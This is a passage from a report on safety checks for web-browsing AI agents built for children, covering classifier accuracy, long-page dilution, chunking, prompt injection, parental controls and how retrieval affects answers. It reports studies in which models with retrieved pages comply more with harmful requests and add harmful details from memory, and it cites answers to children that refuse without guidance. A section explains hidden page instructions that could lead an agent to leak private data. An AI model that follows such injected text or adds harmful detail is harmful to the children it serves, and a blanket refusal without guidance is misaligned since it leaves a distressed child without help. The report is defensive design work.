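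Blocking harmless pages and letting harmful ones through are errors that affect the same children. A page check could block a support group's website for a gay teenager but let through a politely worded article that calls gay people sick. A designer can look for both errors by testing the classifier on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name.

*Toxic Bias* (2023) also found that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Developers usually set a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7, so the higher scores make the same product stricter for a German-speaking child. Any replacement for Perspective needs to be checked for this bias before a school uses it in a second language.

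### Pictures, video and slang

Text alone is a poor basis for judging a video. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had pairs of native speakers label 300 TikTok videos from accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. They used kappa to measure how closely the judgments of four AI models agreed with these labels. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

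The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.17 when it received only the caption and a transcript. It scored 0.38 with the whole video but no caption. Its highest score, 0.42, came with eight still frames and the text, which cost about half as much as uploading the video. The transcript-only browser extension proposed for YouTube would probably have the same weakness as the text-only test.

Even with the frames, Gemini caught only 52 of 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless ones. Recall was 60% in Italy, 51% in Sweden and 33% in France. With about 100 videos per country, those differences may be chance, and many of the videos were in English anyway. The French labellers also agreed with each other least, so their labels were a less reliable standard.

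In the larger audit that followed, Google's safety layer blocked scoring for about 1.1% of the videos. Where Saffari and Pierri could identify the subject, these blocks were most common for nudity and sexually suggestive material. A system that treats a missing score as a pass would let through some of the most explicit videos.

Models have done even worse when the danger is subtle. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested models on 50 YouTube videos with hidden or subtle unsafe content. Most identified the risk in 8% to 16% of the videos, and the best did so in 52%. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are probably better.

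AI-generated videos for young children have problems that many filters don't look for. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a collection of 605 such videos, which three experts in child education labelled for risks to viewers aged about three to six. Common problems included distorted bodies, wrong ideas about how bodies work, and dangerous behaviour that a child might copy. A video of a cartoon child climbing onto a hot stove may contain no blood, nudity or swearing, so a filter can flag it only if its policy covers behaviour that a small child might imitate.

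Slang makes even the text in a video hard for a classifier to judge. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful teen videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or transcripts. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), the language and images of groups that promote eating disorders change quickly, so a classifier trained on last year's examples becomes outdated. Classifiers also detect harmful material less often when people disguise it.

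### Scores that mislead and people who disagree

A high toxicity score does not always mean that most people would object to a comment. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of comments. Benign comments outnumbered toxic ones at almost every score level, and in the highest band the two were about equal. On these comments, a designer would have been badly wrong to treat a score of 0.9 as 90% certainty that a comment was toxic.

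Different services also rank the same text differently. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.72 between Perspective's toxicity scores and those of OpenAI's service on the same tweets. Perspective and Detoxify, which share training data, correlated at 0.85, so Detoxify would probably be less useful than OpenAI's service as a second check on Perspective.

Some of the apparent error comes from the labels. Two people labelled each TikTok video using the same written guidelines, and they disagreed about whether it was harmful in about one case in five. They settled those cases by discussion, and the researchers scored the AI against the agreed labels. Two parents who have never discussed a policy would probably disagree more often.

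Agreement among AI judges doesn't prove that their verdicts are right either. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether answers to requests for media recommendations suited a teenager, and agreed on 85.3% of the verdicts. All three could still share the same wrong idea of what suits a fourteen-year-old.

### Which errors better classifiers can reduce

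Child-specific training has the clearest effect on risks that general models weren't trained to detect. YouthSafe is a version of Aegis further trained on synthetic examples and real chats. Given the same categories, Aegis caught 66% of the risky snippets and YouthSafe caught 89%. The share of harmless snippets wrongly flagged went from about 23% to 21%. Without the synthetic examples, YouthSafe's recall was only 67%. Removing the real chats mainly reduced precision, from 88% to 80%.

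Training can also reduce the computing power a check needs. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes KIDGuardLlama, a small guard model trained to copy a much larger model's ratings of child safety. It gave the same rating 80% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the larger model, not with parents or teachers, and the small model will copy the larger one's mistakes too.

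More capable models should get better at telling a news report from propaganda, or at recognizing what happens in a video. GPT-4o's advantage over Perspective on web pages is evidence of this. Fresh examples can help classifiers with new slang for a while.

Classifiers can also fail because the text they receive lacks the necessary context. YouthSafe missed an exchange in which a young person mentioned being bullied and an AI character responded coolly, but it had classified that exchange without the earlier conversation. *SaplingGuard* (2026) points out that most guard models check only the current message or reply, which isn't enough when the risk depends on the dialogue or the user. Adding the child's age and recent messages could help, but it means sending the classifier more private information about the child. Results from She and colleagues also suggest that extra text can make verdicts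 worse.

People will still disagree about what the policy should block, however good the model is. A classifier can't determine whether a family considers help with cheating unsafe, or whether a ten-year-old may read about an execution.

A designer can find out why a system misjudges pages by giving 100 of those pages to two people who know the policy. If they disagree about a page, the policy needs a clearer rule or another example. If they can decide only after seeing the child's messages, the checker needs that context. If they agree from the page alone, a better classifier or more training examples should help.

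## Checking pages while the agent browses

Even an accurate classifier can evaluate only the text it receives. Suppose an agent answering the witch question finds a link to a long article on an allowlisted museum's website. The system follows the link, downloads the page, runs its scripts, extracts the text, splits it into parts, scores the parts, stores a copy and passes that copy to the model. Most of these steps can make the text the classifier checks differ from the text the model reads.

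### From the link to the text

A link doesn't always lead to the address it contains. If the museum has moved its articles to a new domain, its server redirects visitors there. Software that compares only the first address with the allowlist can let the agent land on a site that nobody approved. When this happens, the final address in the log differs from the requested one. Checking every address along the way takes almost no time, but it blocks some good pages that have moved, so staff have to approve the new addresses.

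The server may also send different visitors different pages. The page can depend on the visitor's country, device, login and earlier visits, and some sites block visitors that look like programs. A reviewer may therefore have approved a version that the agent never gets. Downloading the page twice with different settings and comparing the copies will reveal this. The remedy is to download the page once, without a login or any record of earlier visits, and to use only that copy. The agent then cannot read anything behind a login, including many newspaper archives.

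Many pages arrive almost empty, and scripts fetch the text afterwards. Comments and advertisements often load last, or only when someone scrolls. If the checker uses a simple downloader and the agent uses a full browser, the agent can read a comment thread that the checker never received. The logs will then show more text for the agent than for the checker. Both should work from the same copy of the page. A full browser typically needs a few seconds to load each page and a downloader needs much less, so some designers will prefer to turn scripts off and do without the pages that need them.

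An extraction program then tries to keep the article and remove the menus, advertisements and comments. It sometimes leaves in text that a person looking at the page would overlook. *AprielGuard* (2025) tests a guard model on long documents with unwanted text in places such as a metadata section or a comment thread. Removing comments loses little on a museum's site, but it removes the main content of a forum.

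An assistant can also read more than the page shows, so a check on only the visible text would miss some of what it reads. For example, when someone shares a Google document with Gemini in Chrome, the assistant may read the whole document and not just what is in the tab, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*.

Text extraction discards pictures, so a page with 20 engravings of executions may be reduced to a few dry captions that pass the check. The engravings can't affect the answer if the model receives only text, but they matter if the model can read images, or if the answer displays a picture or links to the page. Very little text from a page with many images is a warning sign. Checking the engravings separately would take 20 more classifier calls. For younger children, it is simpler to leave pictures and links out of the answers.

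### Short passages in long pages

Suppose the museum's article has 6,000 words and 80 of them describe a method of torture in detail. That passage is 1.3% of the text, and many guard models will miss it if they check the article in one piece.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this by inserting short samples from existing safety tests into Wikipedia text of different lengths. It tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. With the strict settings, average recall was 76% when the whole text had 256 words, 45% at 4,096 words and 25% at 32,768 words. The table shows results for some of the models.

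| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Harmless samples wrongly flagged at 4,096 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | 84% | 81% | 69% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 34% |

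WildGuard and Qwen3Guard look equally good on short texts, so a buyer who saw only those results would not know that one of them would be nearly useless on a long article. The last column probably overstates false alarms on ordinary pages, because some of the harmless samples come from tests designed to look harmful. WildGuard also stopped giving readable verdicts on many long texts, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors. A product should skip pages that get no readable verdict, as it would any page without a score.

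Length alone explains only part of the decline. When the text consisted entirely of copies of the unsafe passage, average recall fell much less, from 85% to 68%. The main cause is that other text dilutes the unsafe passage. A guard model produces its verdict at the end of its input, where it gives each earlier word a weight. In the six models whose internals the researchers examined, the total weight on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Passages in the middle were usually harder to detect than those at the beginning or end.

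These pages are artificial, and an unsuitable passage on a real page is usually related to the text around it. That seems to make little difference to recall, which was only about two to four percentage points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a related subject.

Some checkers never read the end of a long page. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a guard that compares each text with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. This guard could suit a children's product, because developers can change its policy by changing the examples. But one of its two components cuts the text off after 256 tokens, or about 190 words. The cutoff hardly affected results on Ronchetti's harmful prompts, because the harmful subject ran through the whole text. It would matter more for an article that begins with a harmless account of village life and turns to harmful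 material after the cutoff.

The other component processes the whole text but scores it from the model's internal state at the final token. On short texts, it scored a random harmful text above a random harmless one 74% of the time. On texts of over 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose to 83% when the component used longer examples for longer texts, scored the text every 256 tokens and averaged the two highest scores.

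### Splitting the page and counting false alarms

If the system splits the museum's article into 20 parts of 300 words, the torture passage makes up 27% of its part. Chen and colleagues tested splitting with six guards, counting a text as unsafe if the guard judged any part unsafe. For 4,096-word texts, splitting into 256-word parts raised the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.79. Other part sizes from 64 to 512 words did about as well.

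More checks also mean more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean parts and its errors are independent, the chance that a clean 20-part page has at least one flagged part is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *LongGuard* probably underestimates how often false alarms would occur on real pages, such as those about history, because it had already removed any Wikipedia text that one of a set of guards flagged as unsafe.

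Because real errors cluster by subject, the filter would block fewer than 18% of clean pages overall, but a large share of those blocked would be about subjects such as history and health.

A designer could raise the threshold until the filter blocks only 5% of clean pages. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.26% per part, and at that threshold the classifier will miss more bad passages. It seems better to remove a single flagged part and block the page only if the classifier flags two or more. With the same 1% false positive rate, this blocks about 1.7% of clean pages and still keeps every flagged passage away from the model. Removing a part may leave a confusing gap in the text. For the worst material, such as instructions for self-harm, one flag should still block the page.

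Cutting the article into parts would also split an 80-word passage in about a quarter of its possible positions, leaving a weaker sign of trouble in each part. Overlapping the parts by 80 words ensures that at least one contains the whole passage, but it raises the number of checks from 20 to 27, about a third more.

Even if a model receives only the parts of a page most relevant to the question, those parts still need to be checked. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), passing on only the most relevant parts reduced the share of harmful requests that six models complied with only slightly, from 46.9% to 45.4%.

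### Delay and price per page

The delay depends mostly on the type of checker. If the speeds Na measured also applied to 300-word parts, checking 20 parts in sequence would take 1.4 seconds with the fast classifier and more than three minutes with the reasoning model. Running the checks at the same time shortens the wait but needs more hardware. A child will probably wait a few seconds for an answer but not three minutes, so a slow model is practical only for the few parts a fast one has flagged, or for pages checked in advance.

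OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so price matters mainly for models that read the designer's own policy. The article has roughly 8,000 tokens and a typical policy has about 500, so checking the whole article at once uses about 8,500. Checking it in 20 parts uses about 18,000, because each check includes the policy again. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, the single check costs 0.17 cents and the 20 checks cost 0.36 cents in total. For 1,000 questions with four such pages each, splitting each page raises the bill from about $7 to $14. Most pages are shorter and would cost less.

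### Pages that change after the check

A museum can edit an article a minute after the classifier approves it, and an advertisement can change every time the page loads. If the system records only that the address is safe, the agent may later read text that the classifier never checked. If the system also stores the approved text, it can compare that text with a new download to detect changes.

The most reliable remedy is to give the model the stored copy that passed the check. A million articles of this length would fit in about 36 gigabytes. Stored copies go out of date, so a designer can let approvals expire, for example after a day for news and after a month for history. A system that rechecks 10,000 stored pages every 30 days checks about 333 a day. Even if every page were as long as the museum's article, this would cost about $1.20 a day at the price above. The software can skip the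 classifier if the text, the policy and the model are all unchanged.

Links can lead the agent away from the approved set. With an allowlist, the software has to check each new address against the list, while open search requires it to put each linked page through the whole sequence of checks. If every page has 20 links, up to 400 pages are two links away and 8,000 are three links away. Limiting the agent to one or two links from the search results reduces delay and risk, but the agent will miss some answers deeper in a site.

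The child may also click a source in the answer. An ordinary link opens the live page, with its pictures, comments and advertisements, rather than the copy that passed the check. The product can show the stored text instead, or open links only in a browser that uses the same allowlist.

### Text addressed to the agent

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that a website, email or document may contain malicious instructions that the user can't see but the agent can. Developers call this prompt injection. An agent that follows the instructions might send private information to a stranger.

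A toxicity classifier isn't built to detect instructions hidden in a web page, because they can be politely worded. Some guard models check for hidden instructions, but attackers can sometimes evade them. A designer should therefore assume that the agent will occasionally read a hidden instruction, and limit the damage that could result.

For adults, Google relies partly on asking the user. The agent may hand control to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. Google also restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task. Google warns that none of this guarantees protection and says that monitoring the agent is the most important safeguard.

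That approach is much weaker with a child. Few ten-year-olds would notice that an agent was sending the wrong form, and many would press "confirm" just to continue. A sandbox for children should therefore remove accounts, payments, forms and messages, so that an instruction to use them has no effect. The agent then can't reserve a library book or enter a competition for the child, which seems a small loss for a product that answers questions.

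Opening a page sends some information to its owner, even if the agent submits no forms or messages. The part of the system that browses should therefore not have access to the child's name, school or earlier conversations, although this makes its searches less personal. Withholding these details also can't stop a malicious page from giving the model false or unsuitable text, so the sandbox doesn't replace the checks on pages and answers.

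### What browsing products allow minors to do

Google and OpenAI have made opposite choices about browsing agents for teenagers. Google doesn't let anyone under 18 use auto browse, the feature that completes tasks on websites. OpenAI leaves its browser on for teenagers unless a parent turns it off.

Google users under 18 may still be able to ask its assistant, Gemini, about pages in Chrome. By default, Gemini reads the open tab, and users can share up to ten tabs. It therefore reads whatever the teenager has found, limited only by the browser's own filters. Google says parents who supervise a child of 13 or older can turn off Gemini in Chrome through Family Link, its parental control app.

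A parent has to turn on the separate Gemini app for a child under 13. Google describes its filters as "not perfect" and doesn't offer the app to supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a page for administrators, describes settings that control which addresses auto browse may use. This is close to the allowlist a school would want for an agent. As of May 2026, however, auto browse wasn't available to organisation-managed accounts, and the age limit would exclude most pupils anyway.

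OpenAI's safe search setting for teenagers was part of its Atlas browser. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its browsing agent would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. A few days after that date, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI, 2026). The estimate can change, and an adult placed in the teen version can verify their age through an outside company (*ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI).

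OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists separate switches for different kinds of web access. One controls the cloud browser, which lets the agent in ChatGPT Work visit public websites, and another controls whether code the agent runs can connect to online services. Both are on by default. Turning off the second one doesn't affect the browser, search, plugins or connected apps, so a parent who uses only that switch may wrongly believe they have cut off the web. None of the listed controls restricts the browser to approved sites, and the list doesn't include safe search.

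Alerts also cover less when a teenager uses the agent. Work doesn't include the notifications about possible eating disorders that apply to ordinary chats, or the notices parents may get when ChatGPT ends an ordinary chat over a serious concern about violence. Parents can't read the conversations in either mode. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then notifies the parent.

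Other products offer parents less detailed control. Microsoft tells young users that a parent may be able to block its assistant, Copilot, or limit when they can use it, through Microsoft Family Safety or device settings. ConductAtlas, a third-party record of companies' terms, reports that the search assistant Perplexity requires users to be at least 13 and requires a parent to accept the terms for older minors. The terms it analyses rely on users' own statements and describe no technical age check.

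Developers of a curated product for ten-year-olds would have to add most of the page checks themselves, because the teen settings that AI makers describe mainly limit what the AI says and which features it has. Those settings do little to restrict which pages it reads.

### What a school's filter can inspect

Schools already have filters, but those that work from a list of addresses can't replace the page checks. Such a filter detects only that a pupil has opened an AI tool, so it can block or allow the whole tool. It can't assess a particular answer, because the tool generates the answer on the spot.

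*Real Time Content Filtering in a World of Generative AI*, from the UK online safety charity SWGfL, compares a list of web addresses to a sensor on a school's door, and live inspection to a motion detector inside the room. A real-time filter analyses text and media as they reach the pupil, so it may be able to judge AI-generated answers, personalised pages and material behind a login, including inappropriate messages in shared documents.

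Not every filter can analyse live content. The Department for Education expects schools in England to know whether theirs can, and SWGfL announced that the test site TestFiltering.com would add a check for this. Passing the check would show that a filter can do it, but not how often it makes mistakes. SWGfL accepts that a school may decide an older filter is adequate if the school also monitors what pupils do and has staff ready to respond quickly.

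Even a real-time filter on the school's network can't check the pages an agent opens on the vendor's servers, which is where a cloud browser runs. Those pages never pass through the school's network. The filter may check the finished answer, but not the museum's article or the comment thread below it. A school that wants to know what the agent read has to get that record from the vendor.

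## Why approved pages can still lead to an unsuitable answer

Curating the pages an agent reads doesn't remove what the model learned in training, which used far more text than any school could review. Suppose every check on the pages works, and the museum's article on witch trials reaches the model without the passage on torture. The model can still describe the torture, because it learned about torture in training.

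Models don't reliably follow an instruction to use only the approved pages. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question and an instruction to answer only from them. Eight of the eleven gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval than without it. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge made almost no difference, which suggests that the stricter instruction had little effect.

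The paragraphs themselves explain only part of the increase. In the 94.7% of cases where none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, Llama 3 8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. When An and colleagues read a sample of such answers, they found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways and sometimes added details from memory. The size of the effect varied greatly among the eleven models tested, all of which are now old. With harmless paragraphs, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

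### Fewer refusals with retrieval

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; not the team that built YouthSafe) compared models without retrieval, agents that could search Wikipedia, and agents that could search the open web. The study used four small open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two of the tests contained harmful requests, and two invited the model to repeat stereotypes. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer or less biased ones.

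The figures below are averages over the five models, calculated from the published results. Ranges in the open-web column cover two different agents.

| Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Wikipedia, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, first harm test | 97% | 80% | 78–83% | 85% |
| Refusals, second harm test | 84% | 63% | 60–61% | 72% |
| Safety score, second harm test | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
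| Bias score, first bias test | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.0–3.2 | 3.4 |

Restricting the agent to Wikipedia was hardly safer than letting it search the whole web. Most of the drop in refusals and scores came with the first retrieved document. When Yu and colleagues went from one document to repeated searches with ten documents each, both fell only slightly further. Better search results didn't restore the lost safety.

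The safety instructions told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On average, they restored roughly a third to two fifths of the refusals lost in the Wikipedia condition. Results varied widely between models. One of the Llama web agents regained its full refusal rate on the second harm test, while GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent refused less often on the first harm test with the instructions than without.

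Retrieval also has benefits worth keeping. On questions about Wikipedia content, it raised Llama's average answer-quality score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. On 250 harmless prompts, it made no significant difference to safety. That is reassuring for ordinary homework, although the scoring wasn't designed for children.

### Whether the page contains the answer

A newer study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), provides more support for page checks. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each model answered every question with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents.

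All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6% of the questions correctly without documents and 41% with the right article. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 16% and 83%. When the articles covered the same subject but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the answer, then supplied it from memory.

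This partly contradicts An and colleagues, who found large increases even with harmless paragraphs. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. Both still support checking pages, since pages that contained harmful answers raised the risk most. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found nearly a thousand harmful questions that Wikipedia could answer, 109 of them about suicide or self-harm, so even an approved encyclopedia needs page checks.

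### Pages that warn against harm

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* examines what happens when a page argues against a harmful behaviour. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, which they graded from strongly opposed to the behaviour to openly helpful. Eight open models from five families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered the requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

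| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An irrelevant page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that helps with the behaviour | 2.91 |
| Any relevant page, fetched as part of answering | 2.66 |
| Any relevant page, already in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Any relevant page, fetched in an earlier step | 2.44 |

In the first four rows, the model fetched the page, if there was one, while answering. Pages full of warnings and counterarguments raised harmfulness by 25% compared with no page. The increase appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five.

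The researchers think a relevant page focuses the model on its subject, and the model then draws on what it learned about that subject in training. The harmful details in the answers were often not on the page. When the researchers hid the words specific to the subject but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. The low score for irrelevant pages also fits this explanation.

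They also found an effect they call commitment bias, in which a model that has already fetched a page in response to a harmful request seems less likely to refuse afterwards. Fetching the page in an earlier, harmless step lowered average harmfulness from 2.66 to 2.44. Adding an unrelated harmless exchange before the request produced only about a third of that drop, so the longer conversation doesn't fully explain it.

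In tests of six commercial models, warning pages raised the score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Fetching the page in an earlier step made DeepSeek's answers worse. A designer using a strong commercial model should therefore expect a much smaller problem than the main results suggest, but can't assume there is none.

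Several common defences fell short:

- **Filtering the pages.** Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39% of the pages that openly helped with the harmful behaviour, and 19% of those that opposed it.
- **Summarising the pages.** Answers based on summaries still scored 0.58 points above answers with no page.
- **Checking the request and page together.** Llama Guard 3 caught 86% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, it caught only 35% of the same pages.

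The last result matters most for children, whose questions are usually innocent.

All of these studies used deliberately harmful requests written with adults in mind. Few ten-year-olds ask for help with a crime, and an answer that is safe for an adult can still be too graphic for a child. So we can't tell from these studies how often a curated agent would give a child an unsuitable answer. They do show that a model can add harmful content to an answer based on harmless pages. Designers have several ways to respond to this problem.

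### Checking the answer before the child sees it

An output check can catch unsuitable material whether it came from a page or from the model's memory. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, 47% of answers based on a fetched page were at least partly harmful, compared with 29% of answers given without a page. When Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, the rates fell to 5.1% and 3.6%, a much larger improvement than any of the page defences achieved.

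The filter also had a false positive rate of 21–25%. Its input included the harmful request, which may have made acceptable answers look worse, so the rate for ordinary homework is probably lower. The designer of a children's product has to measure the rate again with children's questions.

Which answers get flagged also depends on the model that checks them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three guard models judge the same answers. Llama Guard flagged 15% of the answers about fraud and ShieldGemma 0.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged nearly twice as many answers about suicide as Llama Guard did. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three models flagged it, and they still found harmful answers that had passed. These were typically accounts of historical events or nonviolent crimes, or answers that said the information was for education only. A child's history question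 could easily produce such an answer.

The output check should apply the children's content policy, including its rules on tone and emotional dependence, and judge the answer without access to the retrieved pages.

A designer could add a check that removes any statement in the answer that the approved pages don't support. This would target details the model adds from memory, but it would miss harmful details that are on the pages. It would also remove some useful help, such as the model's own explanation of "heresy" when a child doesn't understand the word and the museum's article doesn't define it.

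Checking the whole answer before showing any of it makes the child wait. Showing each sentence as it passes would shorten the wait, but an answer might not become unsuitable until the end, after the child has read most of it, so the longer wait seems worth it for children.

### Separating reading from answering

The drop from 2.66 to 2.44 suggests a simple change to how the agent works. One part of the system can finish searching for and fetching the pages before the answering model receives their text. On a trivia test, fetching the pages first didn't make the answers less useful.

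Separation had a modest benefit, removing about a quarter of the increase that retrieval caused, and putting the page straight into the prompt did almost as well. The researchers also chose the page in advance, so the fetching step never involved the harmful request, whereas a real agent has to search for whatever the child asked. If the same model writes the search query and the answer, some of the commitment may remain. A separate search program avoids this.

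### Telling the model the child's age

An age instruction is even easier to add, and there is good evidence that it improves answers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* introduces KIDBench, a set of 500 questions suited to children aged 7 to 11. The authors wrote them after reading public discussions in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. Each of the ten categories has 50 questions, and the topics include bodies and sex, self-harm, bullying, family problems, cheating at school and harmless curiosity.

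Thirteen models were asked each question with three levels of information about the user. At the lowest level, nothing indicated that the user was a child, as in a question about whether it is all right to lie to make someone happy. The middle level added a clue, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing. At the highest level, the question had no clue, but the instructions told the model that it was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries.

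With no information about the child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Clues raised the average by 0.89 points, and stating the age raised it by a further 0.78. Clues raised individual models' scores by 9% to 47%, and the stated age raised them by another 10% to 30%. Every model scored above 3.8 when given the age, and the best, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 4.98.

Part of the total gain comes from the scoring, because the judge marked a model down for writing for an adult even when it had no sign that the user was a child. But many of the children's questions in the study contained no obvious clue to age, so a model can't rely on the question to reveal it. The makers of a children's product already know roughly how old its users are, so they can include the age band in every prompt without collecting more data.

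Harmful content was a fairly small part of the problem. Of the 6,500 answers given without any clue, the judge found that 88% didn't suit the child's stage of development and 80% didn't do enough to protect the child, such as directing them to a safe adult. About a third were weak on emotional support. A quarter were refusals that offered no guidance, rising to 84% for self-harm questions. An output check that looks only for harmful text would pass such a refusal, even though it doesn't tell a distressed child where to get help.

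Clues about the child reduced most of these failures, but factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% of answers. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Simplifying an explanation can make it wrong, so a designer should check accuracy again after adding an age instruction.

Models also gave poor advice about which adult to tell. Of 65 answers to questions where a parent or relative might be causing harm, a quarter recommended telling a parent or family member without a caveat, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. The instructions for a children's agent should therefore name alternatives to a parent.

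The authors translated the questions without clues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Across all models, scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in the other three languages, and Hindi scores were not significantly different from English scores. The smaller Llama models and Qwen 3 8B had the largest drops in Urdu, while several stronger models did at least as well in Urdu as in English. A good English score is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to a child who writes in Urdu.

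Answers also got worse as conversations went on. In 100 simulated conversations, a model played a child who asked five questions in a row. Some models' scores fell steadily, including those of Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large model. The largest average drop after the first answer was 0.96 points. Stating the age raised the scores but didn't significantly slow the decline. Scores fell mainly because the models gave more standard refusals and less emotional support, rather than more harmful content. Repeating the age instruction at each turn might help, but the study didn't test that.

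KIDBench has clear limits. One model gave all the scores, and nobody checked them against experts' scores, although a child psychologist reviewed the questions and criteria. Human raters found only 70% of a sample of the simulated child's messages clearly childlike. The models also answered without retrieved pages, and an age instruction might lose some of its effect once an agent has pages to summarise, as the safety instructions did in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

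### Models tuned for children

Developers can also train a model further so that it answers children well by default. KIDBench describes one such model, KIDLlama, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. Six stronger models answered children's questions, then revised the answers after DeepSeek criticised them. KIDLlama was trained on about 22,000 answers that received full marks, and then on feedback from the paper's small guard model, KIDGuardLlama.

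Because DeepSeek influenced both the training and the automatic scores, the human comparisons are better evidence. Three people compared KIDLlama with Qwen 3.6 27B, a model more than three times its size, on 90 questions. Each chose KIDLlama more often, 53 to 56 times against 27 to 37 for Qwen. A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology also preferred KIDLlama's answers, which they found clearer and more empathetic, but they thought some answers reassured the child too much and hedged their advice.

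KIDLlama was also better at choosing a safe adult. In a small comparison of 16 answers, it always named a fallback contact such as a teacher or school nurse, while the original Llama model never did.

Tuning of this kind mainly changes how a model answers and doesn't reliably remove what it knows. Further training can also weaken existing protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a method that blocks a model's use of dangerous biological knowledge, and further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. A developer who tunes a model on gentle answers for children should therefore repeat the general safety tests afterwards.

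### Training on children's text

Training a model only on text written for children would directly limit what it remembers, but there isn't enough of that text. For *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) collected over 286,000 documents from 21 sources, such as children's news sites, where editors or moderators had reviewed the material. The collection has about 50 million words, or 68 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 220,000 times as many.

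Nayeem and Rafiei therefore started with RoBERTa, a small model already trained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it further on the children's text to make KidLM. RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Its top suggestion for completing "I am scared of" was "death", while KidLM's was "spiders". KidLM's completions of sentences about 151 social groups were also less toxic than RoBERTa's. The researchers didn't test KidLM on sexual content, hate speech or violent crime.

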